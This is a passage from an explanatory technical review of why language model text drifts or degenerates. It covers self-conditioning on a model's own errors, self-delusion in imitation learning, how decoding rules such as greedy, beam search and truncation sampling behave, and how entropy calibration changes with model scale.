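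Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the puzzle exposes a flaw in next-token prediction. Frydenlund's transformers failed to learn the original task even on graphs with nine nodes, but they could learn it after any of several small changes, most of which kept teacher forcing. One change was to train on arms of different lengths. Another was to name a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last one.

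The lookup shortcut still works under both changes, so it cannot be the whole cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the changes help by supplying easier versions of the same problem. A model that can find the first node when the goal is two steps away has part of what it needs when the goal is four steps away. The original task has no such intermediate cases.

Another experiment suggests that planning is not the main difficulty. Frydenlund had models write out the first and last node of every arm before answering. The models learned to list the first nodes correctly but usually could not match them to the last nodes, even though this matching requires no choice. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

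All of the repairs became less reliable as arms grew longer or more numerous, in tests with at most 5 arms and 15 nodes per arm. Frydenlund infers from the task's sensitivity to small changes that the failure will not carry over to complex tasks, or will be much weaker there. No experiment on natural text supports this inference or the conjecture about stories.

One of Frydenlund's repairs, which is close to scheduled sampling, replaces some of the correct nodes in the training prefix with random ones. On star graphs, the model can then no longer rely on the lookup and has to trace more of the path, so it predicts better even after a correct prefix. Besides the regularisation that Schmidt proposed, this is another way scheduled sampling can improve a model without teaching it to recover from its own mistakes.

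## The view that models read their own mistakes as evidence about the text

A model can also drift because it correctly predicts how flawed text continues. A good predictor uses the prefix to infer what kind of document it is continuing and who wrote it. A page with one spelling mistake is more likely than a clean page to contain another, because some writers make many mistakes and others make few. A good predictor therefore assigns higher probability to further mistakes after one appears. It does this even when the model made the first mistake itself, because nothing in the prefix shows where the mistake came from.

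The model can learn this feedback directly from its training data, because human text contains plenty of misprints followed by further misprints. It can arise even when the prefix is familiar and the model generalises well.

### One mistake and two authors

Suppose that careful authors write 95 per cent of texts and careless authors write the other 5 per cent. A careful author makes a mistake in 1 per cent of sentences, and a careless one in 20 per cent. The chance of a mistake in the first sentence is then 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.0195. If a mistake does appear there, Bayes' rule gives

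$$P(\text{careless}\mid\text{mistake})=\frac{0.05\times0.20}{0.0195}\approx0.51$$

The predicted error rate for the next sentence is now 0.51 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.01, or 10.7 per cent, more than five times the original 2 per cent. A second mistake would raise the probability that the author is careless to 95 per cent. Each clean sentence lowers that probability, but it takes about 14 in a row to undo the effect of one mistake.

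This does no harm if the predictor is perfect and uses plain sampling. By the chain rule, sampling sentence by sentence is then equivalent to picking an author at random, with a 5 per cent chance that the author is careless, and writing the whole text in that author's manner. About half of the samples with a mistake in the first sentence continue carelessly, the same proportion as among human texts that begin with a mistake.

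Treating a mistake as evidence about the author does harm when the mistake has another cause. Suppose a fault in the model puts an ordinary spelling mistake in the first sentence, regardless of the supposed author, and the model predicts perfectly from then on. The mistake is not evidence about the author, but the predictions shift as if it were. Of these samples, 51 per cent continue carelessly instead of 5 per cent. The next 100 sentences contain 10.7 mistakes on average, compared with 2 in human text.

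This mechanism therefore amplifies errors of fit but can't start the drift by itself. A better fit makes the first mistake rarer but doesn't make the model respond less to it. The mechanism is compatible with the self-recovery that He and colleagues observed, because clean sentences also count as evidence about the author.

### Signs that models infer the author

Chess can be used to test whether models make such inferences, because game records list the players' ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in 16 million human games, with the ratings left out of the training text. A simple classifier applied to the larger model's internal activity distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained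 network.

This model won 69.6 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. When games began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7 per cent. Karvonen then added a vector representing high skill to the model's internal activity, which raised its win rate in these games to 43.2 per cent. The same vector raised its win rate in normal games by less than 3 percentage points.

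Karvonen suggests one possible explanation, which is that the model predicts weak play because the random moves look like the work of weak players. The vector recovered about half of the loss, which suggests the model could play better than it did. Unfamiliar positions may account for the other half. The experiment also used random moves rather than the model's own mistakes.

A similar effect occurs in program code, with more realistic errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, a model trained on public code, on 158 programming problems. Before each problem, the researchers placed three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

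The researchers doubt that the prompts were simply unfamiliar, since the bugs were common ones, such as counting one item too many. The gap between the two conditions also grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models are better at matching the quality of the preceding code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) interprets the result this way, noting that buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more bugs. Larger models still wrote more correct code overall.

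### Choices treated as observations

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the difference between observing a choice and making one. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not on what the expert knew.

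When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, because every choice in its training data led to one. The true chance is one half. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the box opened, the two cases require different updates:

$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\qquad\text{but}\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

The left-hand formula applies to the expert, whose choice reveals the location, and the right-hand formula applies to the model. The notation do(a) means that the choice was made without knowing θ, so it reveals nothing about θ. Ortega and colleagues call the result of using the wrong formula a self-delusion.

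If the model also writes what happens next, it generates "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, exactly as in the records, so nothing is wrong with the samples as text. The error matters when the outcome comes from a real box, or when someone relies on the text as a report about the world.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model's first pick, made at random, pays nothing. If the model treats the pick as the expert's, it gives that machine a 33 per cent chance of being the best, up from 20 per cent before the pick. If it treats the pick as its own, the figure falls to 8 per cent. In three runs of 20 rounds, the model that treated its picks as the expert's settled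 on the wrong machine twice. The model that treated them as its own favoured the right machine by the end of all three. Three runs are too few to show how often this failure occurs.

Leo Gao applied similar reasoning to language models in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). A human expert who already knows a fact does not stop to ask about it. A model that imitates the expert without knowing the fact doesn't ask either. It in effect guesses the fact and continues as confidently as if it had observed it. Gao derives this from the identity

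$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

where h is the hidden information. Sampling x directly is equivalent to sampling h first and then writing as someone who knew it. Even a perfect sampler can therefore state invented facts with an expert's confidence.

A guess can also affect everything after it. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and happens to output "Maxwell". Once the name is in the prefix, it looks like it was written by someone who had read the paper, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

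More training data of the same kind would not remove this delusion. Ortega and colleagues contrast it with the problem DAgger addresses, which shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. The delusion remains even if the learner predicts the expert exactly, as long as the expert knows something the learner can't see. It is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden information.

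Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions removes these delusions in the limit. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on a web full of its own text would only confirm its errors. The conclusions differ because Douglas and colleagues include feedback from an environment, which exposes the model's wrong guesses, while retraining on unchecked prose provides no such correction.

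### Self-conditioning in a running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a model's own errors cause more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They gave each model a dictionary mapping common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to the running total and give the new total.

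All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant error rate of 1 per cent per turn would have an 86 per cent chance. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

Longer contexts could cause this decline even without errors. To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a single mistake did not make every later answer count as an error.

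With an error-free history, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history lowered accuracy even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of their context, which after many errors may be another error. The finding fits the Codex result and is hard to explain if the only problem is that small models generalise poorly to faulty prefixes.

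Sinha and colleagues also tried hiding the errors by giving Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it was given, the longer it stayed accurate. The method works here because each new total depends only on the previous one, whereas later parts of a story may depend on its first page. The method also shortens the context, so the result alone does not show that the errors caused the loss of accuracy. *LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the context with splitting a task into isolated steps, and finds that isolation contributes more to reliability.

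### Reasoning models and other explanations

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not make more mistakes after seeing their earlier wrong answers, even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The models may also have worked on each turn independently, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

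Reasoning does not always protect a model from errors in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect draft solutions to a problem and told them to check each draft before solving it themselves. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, Qwen3-32B solved 78 per cent of the selected puzzles with no draft, 43 per cent with one incorrect draft and 25 per cent with two. GPT-5's score on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest fell less, from 91 to 85 per cent with one incorrect draft. The drafts came from a small set of open models, so most were not the tested model's own work.

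Performance still fell when the draft was labeled as wrong in the prompt, and the new solutions to the Game of 24 remained structurally similar to the draft. The idea that the model infers a careless author does not explain this well, because people who label a solution as wrong usually go on to give a better one. It seems more likely that the model copies patterns from its context without inferring anything about who produced them.

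Some errors persist simply because the model continues from them. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records, then raised one of its earlier counts by 10. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the correct count before each message fixed this within two steps. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, the later counts would all be correct because each adds one to the last, so a mistake can persist without the error rate rising.

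*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that long answers with checkable parts usually stayed correct if they had no early errors and usually kept failing if they had many. But accuracy also fell with length when the share of earlier errors was held fixed, so self-conditioning explains only part of the decline.

Long tasks need not fail, either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) challenges the pessimistic conclusions that people draw from the running-sum results, using a calculation that takes 196 dependent tool calls. To make the arithmetic reliable, the method samples each basic operation several times and compares the answers, which removes many errors before they enter the context.

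All of these tasks have right answers, so they provide only indirect evidence about open-ended text. A wrong total is clearly an error, but an odd sentence in a story may be a joke or a change of style. Most of the models were also trained further after learning to predict human text, so their responses to errors may not reflect that text.

A more direct test would have a model without further training continue human documents from just after a natural mistake, and compare its error rate with that of the human authors. Researchers could then repeat the comparison on clean documents with similar mistakes inserted. If the model infers the author from the prefix, its error rate should match the human rate in the first set and exceed it in the second, where the author didn't make the mistake. If it makes more errors than the human authors in both sets, it is also copying mistakes or handling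 them badly.

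## The view that the decoding rule causes degenerate text

The explanations so far attribute the problem to the predictor or its training, but another view is that the decoding rule causes it. Greedy decoding and beam search favour highly probable text, and the most probable text can be very different from a typical random sample, even when the predictor's probabilities are all correct.

### Why the most probable sequence is untypical

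If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. Any particular sequence with 60 heads differs from it at 40 tosses, and at each of those tosses heads is 1.5 times as likely as tails. The all-heads sequence is therefore 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million, times as likely as that sequence.

Yet 100 heads almost never happens. Only one sequence is all heads, and its probability is less than one in 10²². About 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they come up 8 per cent of the time. About 97 per cent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

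Nearly every run of the coin falls in its typical set, the sequences whose average negative log probability per toss is close to the coin's entropy of 0.673 nats. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads average between 0.63 and 0.71 nats. The sequence of 100 heads averages 0.51 nats, which makes it too predictable to be typical.

A greedy decoder with a perfect model of this coin writes "heads" 100 times, and more training could not change that. In text, too, the most predictable word may be a reasonable choice at any one position, but people don't choose it every time. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious. They may be right, but the coin's most probable sequence is untypical even though coin flips involve no speaker.

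### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable text. Suppose a model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.6 and with "Yes" with probability 0.4. One of four equally likely nouns always follows "The", while after "Yes" the text ends with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "The", but no text that starts this way can have a probability above 0.15, whereas the one-word answer "Yes" has a probability of 0.36.

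Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often this happens in machine translation, using 2,169 English sentences translated into German. Their exact search starts with beam search's translation as the best so far, then extends partial translations token by token. Because adding a token always lowers a text's probability, the search can drop any partial translation that becomes less probable than the best complete one found so far.

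| Search method | Missed the most probable translation | BLEU score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 29.3 | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 30.3 | 0% |
| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one, consisting of only the end token. Greedy decoding and beam search worked only because they usually failed to find the empty one.

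An empty translation can be the most probable one even when its probability is low. A 30-token translation with an average probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of about one in 44,000. An empty translation with a probability of one in 10,000 is more probable, though plain sampling would produce it only once in 10,000 attempts. This happens more often with longer sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

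Stahlberg and Byrne consider this a serious failure of the model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, reply that a perfect model can have the same problem if its training data contain a little junk. Suppose a paper could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and that one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then far more probable than any single good abstract, because the probability of a good abstract is divided among 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Plain sampling would still produce a bad text only once in a trillion attempts.

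Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact searches on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found that its most probable response was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 prompts. But when they fixed the output length in advance, the most probable texts from a translation model and a story model were nearly always fluent, as long as the length was not too short. The outputs were at most 12 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about long texts, but it does show that highly probable text can also be good once the search excludes the empty text.

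### GPT-2 under different decoding rules

In open-ended writing, searching for probable text more often produces loops. Holtzman and colleagues' 2019 experiment with GPT-2 Large, described at the start, compared many decoding rules on the same prompts. The last column gives a score called HUSE, which is higher the harder it is for a classifier to distinguish generated text from human text using human ratings and the model's own probabilities.

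| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

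Beam search loops less than greedy decoding here, largely because wider beams produce shorter texts. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately, as the translation models did under exact search.

Top-p did best overall, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Its perplexity is close to that of human text partly because Holtzman and colleagues could adjust p to match it. Truncated sampling also scored almost zero on HUSE at first, because it gives most tokens a probability of zero, so the researchers mixed in 10 per cent of the original distribution and computed the scores from that mixture.

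### Whether the search or the model is at fault

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that critics had judged translation models by a single untypical output. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and compared plain samples, beam search outputs and human translations. The samples were mostly close to the human translations in length and in how often words and word pairs occurred. Beam search outputs differed more from the human translations and were usually shorter.

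The models also spread their probability over a very large number of translations. On held-out sentences from the training sources, the distinct translations among 1,000 samples covered only 16 to 58 per cent of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. For 7 to 29 per cent of these sentences, at least one of the 1,000 samples was empty, and typically only one was. The model's most probable output is therefore a poor indication of what it usually produces.

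Eikema and Aziz add that researchers had studied exposure bias in translation only under beam search and similar rules. These rules lead the model to prefixes that are rare in human text, which worsens the mismatch with training. The GPT-2 measurements by Arora and colleagues fit this argument, since greedy decoding and beam search had the largest excess errors.

Single samples were still worse translations than beam search outputs. On the held-out sentences, they averaged 25.9 on METEOR, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 29.4 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz reply that a translation system should use the whole distribution instead of a single sample. Their version of minimum Bayes risk decoding draws 30 samples and outputs the one that is on average most similar to the whole set, which scored 30.2. It is unlikely to choose an empty translation, because an empty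 translation resembles almost none of the other samples.

This evidence shows that the model does not cause all of the degeneration, but it does not rule out the model as a partial cause. A sample can have the right length and word frequencies without making sense, and single sentences are too short to show drift over a page.

*The Difficulties of Text Generation using Autoregressive Language Models*, a blog post from the GPT-2 period, attributes degenerate text to training instead. It argues that an ideal model would already account for how rarely people write repetitive text, so its most probable text would not be repetitive. The coin example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. At GPT-2's average perplexities, a 200-token greedy text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵, and a human passage of the same length about 10⁻²¹⁹. If a repetitive loop also had a probability of 10⁻³⁵ in the distribution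 of human text, nobody would ever have written it, yet it would be far more probable than any particular ordinary passage.

GPT-2 may still give loops much more probability than it should. Nobody knows whether the true probability of such a loop is 10⁻³⁵ or 10⁻³⁰⁰, so a loop's high probability under GPT-2 isn't enough to tell whether the model is wrong.

### Truncation as the removal of noise

Truncation has a different purpose from the search for probable text. It keeps the sampling random but removes tokens that the model is thought to overrate. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

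$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\lambda\,p(x_t\mid x_{<t})+(1-\lambda)\,u(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here p is the true distribution and u is a smoothing distribution that is roughly uniform over the vocabulary. The weight λ is close to 1 and can vary with the prefix. Log loss encourages this smoothing because the penalty for an observed token grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero. When a model can't distinguish impossible tokens from rare ones, it minimizes its expected loss by giving all of them a little probability.

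For example, let λ be 0.99 and let the vocabulary have 50,000 tokens. Each token gets a probability of only 0.0000002 from smoothing, which adds at most about 0.01 nats per token to the log loss. But on average one sampled token in 100 comes from the noise, so 87 per cent of 200-token samples contain at least one. Removing every token with a probability below one in a million and rescaling the rest recovers p almost exactly, apart from tokens that people use less often than that. If this picture is right, truncation works well because it corrects an error in the model.

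Hewitt and colleagues use a 5-gram model to illustrate the danger of smoothing. The model predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its data. Its text is locally coherent without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing the text turns into nonsense as soon as the model draws a word that never followed those four, because the new four-word history is not in the data either. A neural network can generalise to histories it has never seen, so one stray token would harm its text less than it harms the 5-gram model's.

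The picture also suggests which tokens to remove. A token with a fairly high probability can't be mere noise, yet top-p sometimes removes such tokens. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p with p = 0.95 deletes every alternative, including "was". Hewitt and colleagues propose eta-sampling, which removes a token only if its probability is below

$$\eta=\min\left(\epsilon,\ \sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}\right)$$

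where h is the entropy of the next-token distribution and ε is a small constant, such as 0.0009. When many continuations are plausible, h is large and the threshold falls, so more tokens survive. Raters who saw the opening and the end of long documents preferred eta-sampling to top-p in 53 per cent of comparisons and top-p in 40 per cent. In a smaller comparison, they preferred the human ending to either.

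*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) proves that removing all tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. This guarantee is weak because it allows tokens that people would write only once in a billion times.

Truncation removes the tail of human text along with the noise. Hewitt and colleagues warn that it could stop models from mentioning names and topics that are already rare. They also say it is very hard to work out which whole texts a token-by-token rule excludes.

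The loss becomes obvious when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) did this with GPT-2 and top-p sampling at p = 0.80. The model's perplexity on held-out text rose from 50 to 2,189. Its vocabulary also narrowed. The chance that two words picked at random from its output were the same rose from about 0.9 to 2.1 per cent. With untruncated samples, that chance fell to 0.5 per cent, so the output became more varied than at the start. Repeated training exaggerates both effects, but it shows that truncated sampling makes the text less varied and untruncated sampling makes it more varied.

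### What the decoding rule cannot explain

The decoding rule is a good explanation for bland and repetitive text under greedy decoding, but it does not explain how a particular loop starts or why the model continues it.

Plain sampling draws exactly from the model's distribution, so any incoherence beyond that of human text must come from the model's probabilities rather than the decoding rule. A plain sample normally lies in the model's typical set, but *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* points out that even a small error per token can make this set differ greatly from the typical set of human text. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) argues against sampling directly from the model's typical set because the model differs from the true distribution.

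Truncation often makes samples coherent because it removes tokens with low probability, where many of the model's harmful errors lie. Its success does not show that plain sampling was the wrong rule. Truncation can't help when the model gives a wrong token a high probability. For example, the model that can read only the last 100 tokens of a story gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of one half each, and no reasonable cutoff would remove the wrong animal.

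### Recent recommendations

Newer truncation rules are mostly designed to cope with high temperatures. Min-p, a popular one, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Its developers claimed better quality and diversity than older methods. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined their evidence and found no advantage on benchmarks when every method was tuned over the same number of settings. A new human evaluation by min-p's developers also showed no improvement.

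La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, examined whether truncation improves accuracy at the temperatures people use, mostly between 0.6 and 1.0. The study tested 13 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on school mathematics and a harder multiple-choice test.

Under plain temperature sampling, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their outputs ran to the token limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. All 13 models used the same decoding rule, so the difference must come from the models. Post-training matters, because Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but Hermes-3 lost half as much.

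Truncation helped where the text had collapsed. At temperature 1.3, the best truncation method for each fragile model and task brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. On the six robust models that La Rosa tested with truncation, no method improved on plain temperature sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. La Rosa recommends choosing the model and temperature together, and using truncation or a lower temperature only if accuracy falls. With only 50 questions per task, the study could have missed a gain of up to nine points. It did not test open-ended writing, which truncation was originally designed for.

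For higher temperatures, other researchers recommend cutoffs that adapt automatically. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) notes that top-p and min-p allow more poor tokens as the temperature rises. Its rule sets the cutoff at a sharp drop among the model's top scores before temperature is applied, so the set of allowed tokens is the same at every temperature. *p-less Sampling* (2025) calculates its cutoff from the whole next-token distribution, so users have no threshold to tune.

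None of these cutoffs takes account of where a token leads. Entropy-aligned decoding instead estimates the entropy of the next k tokens after each candidate, written H(x) here, and reweights the candidates:

$$q_\alpha(x\mid x_{<t})\propto q(x\mid x_{<t})\,e^{-\alpha H(x)}$$

Developers choose α to minimise log loss on held-out text. This can't increase that loss, because α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Truncation makes the loss infinite if the text contains even one token it removed. In the method's own tests, language models used as judges rated its stories and summaries above those from top-p, top-k and min-p.

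For a fixed α, the weight only rises or only falls as entropy increases. A positive α therefore penalises gibberish but favours tokens that lead to predictable text, including loops, although the paper claims that the weighting discourages both repetition and gibberish.

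## Does plain sampling drift in practice, and does scale reduce it?

Researchers can measure drift under plain sampling only indirectly, because the distribution of human text is unknown. They can compare how uncertain the model is at each step of its own output with how well it predicts human text.

### Entropy calibration

The entropy per step at position t is

$$H_t=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[-\log q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

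where the texts x are plain samples from the model q. The log loss at the same position, L_t, is the same average over human texts. A model is entropy calibrated if the two totals over a whole text are equal. A perfect predictor is calibrated at every position, because its samples and human texts have the same distribution.

If entropy is above log loss, the model's samples are less predictable to it than human writing is. Cao and colleagues scored excerpts with MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of texts resembles human text, and found that quality dropped when entropy was too high or too low.

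The gap can have two sources. Let G_t be the model's average entropy at position t when the prefix is human. Then

$$H_t-L_t=(H_t-G_t)+(G_t-L_t)$$

The difference G_t − L_t shows whether the model is too uncertain or too confident about human text. The overconfident model that gave tea a probability of 90 per cent, when people choose it 70 per cent of the time, has an entropy of 0.33 nats and a log loss of 0.76 nats. The difference H_t − G_t exists only because the model's own prefixes differ from human ones. If it grows as the text goes on, the samples are drifting.

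### The first measurements

Braverman and colleagues introduced the test in 2019 and proved a limit on the gap. If the model's KL divergence from the text distribution averages at most ε nats per token, then over T tokens the entropy per token and the log loss per token differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\log M+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)$$

where M is the size of the vocabulary. The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to −log q, after mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the model so that no text has a probability near zero.

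The limit grows with the square root of the length and soon becomes too loose to be useful. With ε at 0.001 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 4.9 nats at 100 tokens and 15.3 nats at 1,000. The second figure is higher than the maximum entropy of a next-token distribution over that vocabulary, which is 10.8 nats. A model with low log loss can therefore drift severely, as the two-state chain without recovery does, but it does not have to.

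Braverman and colleagues then measured the entropy of the 700th generated word for four models of the time, using more than 500 samples that each began from human text. They reported perplexities, and the last column of the table gives the rise in nats.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on own samples | Rise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 | 0.47 |
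| Recurrent network | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 | 0.51 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 | 0.95 |

On human text, GPT-2 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words, and by the 700th word of its own text that number had risen to 61. The human text was New York Times articles, because GPT-2's training and validation data were not public. Part of the rise could therefore come from samples moving from news into other kinds of web text.

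The two models trained on Google Billion Words had almost the same log loss, but the recurrent network's entropy rose more than twice as much. Log loss predicted drift poorly for this pair, though the models had different architectures.

### A toy model of rare tokens

If drift comes from imperfect prediction, larger models with more training data should drift less. Cao and colleagues use a toy model to estimate how quickly drift could shrink with scale. The toy model assumes that a language model must give some probability to the many rare tokens in its training data, but hasn't learned to predict what follows them.

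The training data are m tokens, drawn independently. The i-th most common token has probability

$$p_i=\frac{Z}{i^{\alpha}}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The larger α is, the faster the probabilities fall. The toy model writes by picking tokens at random from its training data. Once it emits a token that occurred only once in training, the text derails for good, and every later token has C extra nats of entropy.

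Let s be the chance of emitting such a token at any step. While st is small, it is roughly the share of samples that have derailed by step t, so

$$H_t\approx H_0+s\,t\,C$$

The entropy per step rises in a straight line, and the total excess over a text grows with the square of its length.

The chance that token i occurs exactly once among m training tokens is about m p_i e^(−m p_i). This is substantial only when m p_i is near 1, so most of the tokens seen once have a probability near 1/m. Setting Z/i^α equal to 1/m puts them near rank (Zm)^(1/α), and their number is proportional to that rank. Each accounts for one of the m training tokens, so dividing their number by m gives

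$$s\propto\frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m}=m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

An exact sum over all ranks changes only the constant. If α is 2, the exponent is −0.5, and a hundred times more data makes derailment ten times rarer. If α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary text, the exponent is close to 0, because more data introduces new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes others familiar.

The training data of real models includes nearly every word, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to concepts, which may be as unevenly distributed as words.

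In the toy model, derailed text also never recovers, unlike in the models that He and colleagues tested. Adding recovery would change the amount of drift more than the exponent. If derailed text recovered at a fixed rate r, much larger than s, the excess entropy would level off near sC/r, which is still proportional to s. Drift would fall faster than predicted only if larger models also recovered faster.

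### Measurements on base models

Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models, meaning models with no further training on instructions, from four families: Pythia (0.4 to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Each model continued 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103, stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, and solutions to programming problems from CodeContests. The model saw the first 128 tokens of the human text, plus the prompt or problem if there was one, and then wrote up to 1,024 tokens by plain sampling.

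As position increased, the models' log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy on their own samples rose. Entropy rose about as fast for large models as for small ones in the two prose datasets, but more slowly for larger models in code.

To summarise the effect of size, Cao and colleagues subtracted average log loss from average entropy and fitted a power law of the form

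$$\text{calibration error}\propto m^{b}$$

with the number of parameters as m. They estimated α from the 5,000 most common words in each dataset.

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent, 1/α − 1 | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 0.918 | +0.09 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0.0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

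With an exponent of −0.10, multiplying m by k divides the error by k^0.1. Dividing the error by 10 therefore takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as much data, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. At the −0.13 that Cao and colleagues found for newer models on prose, dividing the error by 10 takes about 50 million times as much data, and at −0.35 for code it takes about 700 times as much.

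The newer families did improve somewhat with scale. An exponent of −0.13 implies that a 72-billion-parameter model has about half the calibration error of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Cao and colleagues speculate that the newer families scale better because their developers finished training on cleaner and less varied data, but most developers have not published the details.

The agreement with the toy model is suggestive but weak, because it rests on three datasets, and the older families fit the prediction for code only loosely. The formula for an unlimited vocabulary also requires α above 1. Below that, the probabilities can't sum to one, so the predicted +0.09 for Wikipedia has no clear meaning. Finally, the prediction is about the amount of data, but the fits use the number of parameters. The two are interchangeable only if developers increase them in proportion.

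Memorisation could also hide some improvement. Some of the low-entropy samples were word-for-word copies of training text, so the models had probably seen parts of the Wikipedia test set. If larger models memorise more of it, their log loss falls even if their writing doesn't improve, which widens the gap between entropy and log loss. Cao and colleagues also generated the samples with full models but computed the probabilities with compressed 4-bit versions. This mismatch raises the measured entropy slightly, but it probably raises the log loss too.

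### Lower temperature and instruction training

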